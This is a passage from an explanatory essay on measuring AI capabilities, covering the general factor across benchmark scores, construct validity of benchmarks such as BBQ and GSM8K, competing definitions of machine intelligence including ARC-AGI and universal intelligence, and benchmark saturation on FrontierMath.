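The progress is real, since the 2026 models in the example are better at both skills. But it would be a mistake to choose between two new models for a translation job based on their chess scores.

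Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured the effect of time on scores from five benchmarks of general knowledge, science, programming and mathematics. Only 19 models had scores on all five. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. After Krakauer removed this trend, the benchmarks still correlated .71 on average, and the leading component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%.

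If date explains about 60% of the variation in each benchmark, it contributes .60 to the average correlation between benchmarks. The remaining 40% contributes .40 × .71, or .28. The total, .88, is close to what a leading component of 90% implies. By this rough estimate, progress over time would account for about two-thirds of the correlation and leave the other third unexplained.

### Allowing for size

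Size can create a general factor in the same way as time, since larger models tend to be better at most things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of task from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and working out what shape a piece of code would draw. Scores on different tasks correlated .64 on average, and .48 after allowing for the number of parameters. With this adjustment, a model above average on one task has a 66% chance of being above average on another, down from 72%.

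A general factor in the original scores accounted for 72% of what the tasks had in common, and it was moderately related to the AI models' size. Kearns argues that what earlier researchers called an ability was partly the number of parameters. A new statistical model that included size had two large factors (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%) instead of one dominant factor.

But including size did not cause the dominant factor to split. Kearns had also rescaled the scores, because a gain of five points means more near the top of a test. On two-choice questions, for example, going from 90% to 95% counts about twice as much on the new scale as going from 70% to 75%. Rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The fall from .64 to .48 is therefore better evidence that size matters than the change in the factors is.

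### Do economic benchmarks measure something else?

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work, and companies may consult them when deciding which model to buy. If these benchmarks only measured the general factor again, there would be little reason to report them separately. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether they do, using a leaderboard captured from the company Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026 that covered 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, so the same model can appear several times. Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (operating a computer through typed commands), and two tests of multi-step tasks done with software tools.

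Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results come from those. Zhu wrote down four predictions, with pass marks, before analysing the data.

As predicted, a single factor dominated. All the benchmarks correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of .79. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, which is the variation that the factors explain. Release date explained 50.5% of the variation in models' scores on this first factor.

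Another prediction was that adjusting every benchmark for release date would lower the first factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, to 59.6%, so Zhu counted the prediction as failed. The shortfall of 0.1 points is much smaller than the margin of error, as the true change could be anything from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of 33. When each model appeared only once, the share fell by 24.1 points.

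The third prediction, that the economic benchmarks would form a factor of their own, also failed. Zhu kept a factor only if it described more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size, and only one factor passed. When the analysis was set to produce three factors, the economic benchmarks did group together, but the factors were closely related. With only 96 configurations, the test could have missed a small economic factor.

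Zhu tested the remaining prediction, about forecasting, by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factors. With linear methods, which add up weighted scores, the average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. This gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth.

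The single average predicted better than the three factors with methods based on decision trees, which split models into groups by their scores. These methods were less accurate overall, so the linear result deserves more weight. But an advantage that depends on the forecasting method is weak evidence for several distinct abilities. Three factors also improved predictions for most of the academic benchmarks, so the gain was not specific to economic tasks. Because the 11 benchmarks included the other three economic ones, the test could not show what economic benchmarks add as a group.

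The structural and forecasting results that Zhu presents as a disagreement are easy to reconcile, because models differ mostly along one dimension but also have smaller strengths and weaknesses that a sensitive forecast can use. A buyer comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one could rely on the average score, but one choosing between two models released in the same month should look at the benchmarks closest to the work, because much of what separates old models from new ones doesn't help tell those two apart.

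### Do benchmarks measure what their names say?

Zhu tested whether one group of benchmarks stands apart from the rest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested many groups at once. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. After excluding eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they applied Campbell and Fiske's principle that measures of the same thing should agree with each other more than with measures of different things.

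Most capability labels did not mark out a distinct group of benchmarks. Models ranked in much the same order across benchmarks labelled "reasoning", but they often ranked in that order on benchmarks labelled "knowledge" too. Summarisation was the only label whose benchmarks ranked models differently from the rest.

Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before making these comparisons, and a strong general factor can hide real differences. Suppose every benchmark loads .90 on a general factor, and a separate reasoning skill adds .05 to the correlation between two reasoning benchmarks. The two would correlate .86 with each other and .81 with a knowledge benchmark, a gap that is easy to miss with 53 models. The study is good evidence that a label such as "reasoning" is little help in predicting which models will score highest, but weaker evidence that reasoning and knowledge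 are the same thing in a model.

Krakauer removed the general factor from the five benchmarks. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at .59, and simple arithmetic and programming at .53, but seven of the ten pairs now correlated negatively. These negative correlations, which Krakauer reads as a sign of specialisation, result mostly from removing the factor. When five benchmarks count about equally towards a factor, removing it leaves each model's differences from its own average, and these must add up to about zero. The average correlation between benchmarks will then be close to −.25 even if no model specialises, and Krakauer's was −.24.

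Safety benchmarks labelled "bias", "refusal" (declining harmful requests) or "safety detection" often correlated poorly with others that had the same label, and some of the correlations were near or below zero. So a good score on one bias benchmark gives little reason to expect a good score on another. This does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, because safety may consist of several separate things.

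One popular bias benchmark, BBQ, behaves like a reasoning test. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it missed that the passage leaves the question open. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by .15 on average. Burnell and colleagues had found the same pattern in much older models, where BBQ loaded almost entirely on the reasoning factor.

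Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model. A new model could therefore appear less biased just because it is better at reading comprehension.

Whether two benchmarks shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by an AI judge, predicted their correlation about twice as strongly as whether they shared a label. Results for race and gender from one bias benchmark were also more alike than results for gender from two different benchmarks. The halo effect is a similar fault in people's ratings of one another.

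### How the machine factor compares with the human one

The positive correlations are at least as strong in models as in people, even after adjusting for size or release date. In the table, Krakauer's first figure is estimated from the share of the leading component. Zhu's second figure is also an estimate, and it assumes that release date affects benchmark scores only through the general factor.

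| Group tested | Adjustment | Average correlation before | Average correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | None (age groups already separate) | .45–.50 | |
| Kearns, 4,395 models | Size | .64 | .48 |
| Zhu, 96 configurations | Release date | .79 | .65 |
| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | .87 | .71 |

For both people and models, one number is a reasonable summary of scores on a varied set of tests, but it does not explain those scores. Thomson's model of many small processes could apply to machines too.

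Unlike the people who take intelligence tests, though, AI models are designed by developers who know the benchmarks and try to improve their models' scores on them. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and that the mix of models changes quickly. Many models are also altered copies of others. A factor found in one year's models may therefore not describe the next year's.

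Krakauer suggests that the general factor is already weakening as models specialise. The average correlation between four benchmarks fell from .90 among models from 2023 and early 2024 to .43 among those from late 2024 onwards. But the later group had only four models, and Zhu found a strong general factor in July 2026.

Specific training can also improve one of a model's skills while weakening another. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning (a correlation of .44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−.50). A general factor can hide such trade-offs because most models differ far more in overall quality than in their balance of skills.

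The causes of the general factor are easier to investigate in AI models than in people, because developers can train the same kind of model at several sizes and see which test scores rise. Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment by Anil and colleagues (2023), who tested versions of Google's PaLM 2 with between about 4 and 16 billion parameters on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, though not evenly across the benchmarks.

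Model size is one cause of good scores across different tests, but it accounted for only 29% of the variation in the general factor among the models that Ilić and Gignac studied (a correlation of .54). Size could also raise scores on many tests without increasing a general ability, because a larger model may have room for more separate skills.

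## How should machine intelligence be defined and measured?

A general factor summarises how AI models differ on benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether what the benchmarks have in common should be called "intelligence". Researchers first have to decide what the word means for machines. They might judge a system only by its results, by how efficiently it learns, or by how closely its abilities match a person's. A machine that looked up every answer in a huge table could count as highly intelligent by the first standard but barely intelligent by the second.

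### Success in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007) expresses this definition as a formula. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to them with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but an intelligent agent will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.

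The formula adds up the agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Intelligence is therefore a weighted average of success across all computable environments, and simple environments count most.

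Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs were 3, 5 and 10 bits long. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.8 in each of the first two and nothing in the third scores 0.125, while a specialist that earns 1 in the third and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low for the same reason.

The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests reward the same preference. They expect 2, 4, 6, 8 to be continued with 10, although a more complicated formula fits those numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters*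 (2019) objects that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet success in them barely affects the score. Any weights with a finite total must be close to zero for most of an infinite list, but they need not favour simplicity so strongly.

Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can find K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) offers a way to estimate the score.

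A more serious problem is that K depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the theoretical computer that runs the programs. Changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, as Legg and Hutter note, but a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that in a suitable language even an agent that never does anything gets almost the highest possible score. For example, an environment could reward agents forever if their first action is to do nothing, and otherwise never reward them. In a language that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, an idle agent scores over .999 and an agent that starts by doing something scores under .001.

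One reply is that such languages are contrived, and that researchers could require one that an ordinary language can imitate with a short program. Leike and Hutter answer that this only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary language. An earlier attempt to identify a natural choice of language mathematically had also failed. The formula shows that a precise definition can cover every possible agent, but it cannot help rank two real AI models. It is also hard to prove wrong, since nobody can check whether agents with high exact scores do well at things that people consider intelligent.

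### Learning new skills efficiently

Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of answers would be intelligent if it worked in enough environments. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, which excludes the table. In simplified form:

intelligence = skill reached on unfamiliar tasks / (built-in knowledge + experience)

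The full definition averages over a range of tasks and gives more credit for tasks less like those the system has practised. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same level at a new game, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent under this definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that this covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence.

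Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, consists of visual puzzles. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal, so the solver has to work them out by playing. Legg and Hutter argued in 2007 that good tests need this kind of interaction.

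*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25% in 2026, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The table gives recent ARC-AGI-3 scores from Faisal, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and an October 2026 EconoTimes report.

| System | Test setup | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tufa Labs | Competition entry (winner) | 72.56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard software | 62.7% |
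| GPT-6 Astra | Adapter for OpenAI's own system | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapter for OpenAI's own system | 100% |

The software that connects GPT-6 Astra to the games accounts for most of the 37-point gap between its two scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other condensed long records. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. Scores measure the model and the software together. The official software makes it easier to compare models, while OpenAI's may better show what a customer's system can do.

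*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the main objection to Chollet's approach, which is that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this by changing the format from grids to games. The two teams that led on the grids also took the first two places on the games, in reverse order. But a team can build a separate system for each test, and both tests use visual puzzles. Better evidence would come from testing unrelated skills. If systems with high ARC scores needed just as much practice as others to learn an unfamiliar programming language, ARC would be a poor measure of learning in general.

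Accuracy also does not measure efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore shows cost per task as well as accuracy, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% cost $26,000. But that cost excludes what the model learned in training, which Chollet's definition counts as experience. A score of 100% shows that a system can solve unfamiliar games, but not how much experience it needed to do so.

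### A human profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mind. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a layered model of human abilities, and weights them equally in its score.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
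| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These models date from 2023 and 2025, so their totals don't show how well today's best systems would do. The scores for separate abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, an ability a tester might check by asking it to summarise the end of a story it read the day before.

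Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that adding up equal marks treats intelligence as a checklist, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would be severely limited, and they recommend publishing the profile with the total. Publishing the profile helps users, but it doesn't justify the sum. They compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, whereas a sum lets strong parts make up for weak ones. If they multiplied the ten marks instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero.

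The ten abilities also come from correlations among people, but studies of AI models have mostly found one dominant factor. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, which is a good reason to use the ten abilities as a list of what a machine should be able to do. To show that each mark measures a separate ability in a model, researchers would need the kind of evidence Campbell and Fiske recommended, such as two working memory tests whose scores correlate more with each other than with scores on a mathematics test.

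The framework specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. Testers can therefore write questions that no model has seen, but two testers may give the same model different marks.

### Rating what each task demands

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start from the tasks. In the 1990s Hernández-Orallo helped develop the C-Test. It uses letter series like those in intelligence tests, but their difficulty is calculated from the programs that could generate them. The series a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12, because the solver has to separate two interleaved series.

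No one can calculate the difficulty of most real tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, uses 18 written scales instead. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on them, describes how the language model GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on how much logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science and so on it requires. Comparing these ratings with a model's right and wrong answers gives a profile of its abilities.

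Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks that need reasoning at level 2, half of those at level 3 and 10% of those at level 4. Its reasoning is then at about level 3. If its attention is also at level 3, it will probably fail a task that needs reasoning at level 2 but attention at level 5. Its average benchmark score would not predict this failure. The scales can also show what a benchmark tests. If the questions in a "reasoning" benchmark differ mainly in how much scientific knowledge they need, its scores will mostly reflect knowledge.

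The ratings describe difficulty as people see it, so a machine may find a task easy that the scales rate as hard, or the reverse. The rater is also a language model, which can make mistakes. But bad ratings would give bad predictions, and Zhou and colleagues compare different raters and test whether the demands of a new task predict if a model will succeed. Their proposal is therefore the easiest of the four to prove wrong. Good predictions still would not show that "logical reasoning" is a single ability inside a model, just as a block test can pick out good workers without measuring intelligence.

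### How researchers build benchmarks in practice

Most benchmark makers have no comparable theory of what their scores mean. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, the finding that Branford and Kraft cited, and the reviewers counted even papers whose authors merely suggested that their design better captured what users want. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

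The review's percentages are approximate because its reviewers did not always agree. Two reviewers each examined 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged .524. On a yes-or-no question, that is equivalent to giving the same answer 76% of the time. Even so, a large share of benchmarks clearly lack evidence that their makers could have provided.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which can be illustrated with GSM8K, a benchmark of primary school word problems. In a typical problem, someone with 32 pens buys six bags of nine and two bags of six, and the model has to work out that they now have 98. The benchmark's makers call the skill multi-step mathematical reasoning, and a program checks whether the model's final number exactly matches the correct answer.

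1. Define what the benchmark measures. "Multi-step reasoning" could mean only choosing the right steps, or also doing the sums correctly.
2. Measure nothing else. A model that writes "ninety-eight" may lose the mark for its format, so the makers should test formatting separately or allow another try.
3. Use representative questions. Problems with small numbers will not show whether a model can handle large ones.
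4. Admit the limits of reused questions. Anyone who adapts GSM8K should report scores on both the old and the new version.
5. Prepare for contamination. GSM8K is public, so the makers of a successor should keep some problems secret.
6. Use statistics to compare models. With 1,300 problems, the difference between 95% and 96% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so it could easily be luck.
7. Analyse the errors. Adding 54 and 12 wrongly is a different weakness from forgetting the pens the person already had.
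8. Justify the claim of validity. If GSM8K measures multi-step reasoning, its scores should also predict success at other tasks with several steps, such as planning a journey.

The sixth recommendation takes a few minutes with a calculator, but the eighth could take years because it requires a theory of what else should go with multi-step reasoning.

### What a claim about reasoning commits a researcher to

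Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, compare evaluating generative AI to measuring democracy or ideology. Social scientists start with a broad concept and narrow it to an explicit definition before designing an instrument to measure it. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often skip the definition. For example, the makers of the MATH benchmark had general problem-solving in mind, while those of FrontierMath wanted to know whether AI could contribute to mathematical research. Both describe their subject as mathematical reasoning, but a high score on one need not mean a high score on the other.

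An explicit definition also lets people without technical training find mistakes. Suppose a company measures how often its chatbot demeans people by counting phrases such as comparisons to animals. Disabled people might point out that the definition leaves out calling them "inspirational". An engineer who checked only whether the program counted the listed phrases correctly would not notice the omission.

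Current benchmarks can rank similar models consistently, which partly supports some AI researchers' view that the benchmarks are flawed but work well enough. Wallach and colleagues answer that working "well enough" is no longer sufficient when hospitals, schools and companies rely on the systems. They also do not want researchers to simply give machines human tests, which would skip the work of deciding what the scores mean.

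In March 2026 Freiesleben argued that any claim about a broad capability such as reasoning needs a network of tested relations, the method that Cronbach and Meehl proposed for psychological tests. Researchers should draw up the network before writing any questions. For reasoning, the network would include narrow tasks, such as continuing a series, drawing logical conclusions and planning, as well as links to other abilities, such as working memory. Each task needs its own validated test. A benchmark containing only logic puzzles would leave out most of what people mean by reasoning.

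Suppose one model beats another on a new reasoning benchmark. If the benchmark measures reasoning, the winner should also do better at planning, and by more than its overall lead would predict. If it leads only on logic puzzles, its developer should claim only that it is good at those. In a similar check, Desai and colleagues found that "reasoning" benchmarks rank models much as "knowledge" benchmarks do, which is evidence against giving them separate labels.

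Some researchers would prefer to look inside a model for the mechanism that causes its answers. Freiesleben replies that they have so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow tasks, such as recognising the Golden Gate Bridge or doing simple arithmetic. Until someone finds one for reasoning, a network of relations is the more practical way to test the claim. As in psychology, though, researchers can often explain away a failed prediction.

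### When it is enough to test the task

Someone who wants a machine for one job may not need to measure its general ability. If a hospital wants software to summarise patients' letters, doctors can mark 500 summaries without deciding whether the software is intelligent. McClelland similarly advised employers to test people on samples of the work. Yet fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

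Testing software on the task itself also has limits. If the software makes a dangerous mistake in one summary out of 1,000, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 500 will contain none. People also use the same general-purpose model for thousands of jobs, many of which its developer never thought of. The hospital should still test the summaries, but a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release can't test every job. The regulator also needs a theory of broader abilities and measures that predict performance on tasks nobody has tried.

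### When a benchmark stops separating models

Even a well-designed benchmark can quickly become useless for comparing the best models. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and the best score on it was about 5% in July 2025. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

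The formula that Ho and colleagues use to put models on one scale shows why. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit more capable scores 73%. For a model already four units above the difficulty, another unit raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, about a twentieth of the earlier gain. When scores are this close, a few faulty questions could change which model ranks first. The narrow range of scores also weakens correlations with other tests, much as it does at a college that admits only high scorers.

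Saturation doesn't mean that the models cheated. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, that it and Epoch AI kept this secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This was a good reason to be suspicious of o3's score, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss later progress, because AI systems have also solved open problems whose answers nobody could have leaked.

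Intelligence tests last longer because people change slowly. Even at the height of the Flynn effect, test makers could keep up by resetting the average every so often, whereas the makers of Tier 4 had only 14 months. They can write harder problems, but a score of 20% on the new set would be hard to compare with 97.6% on the old one. To make the scores comparable, they would need to give both sets to some of the same models, including weaker ones that still get many of the old problems wrong.
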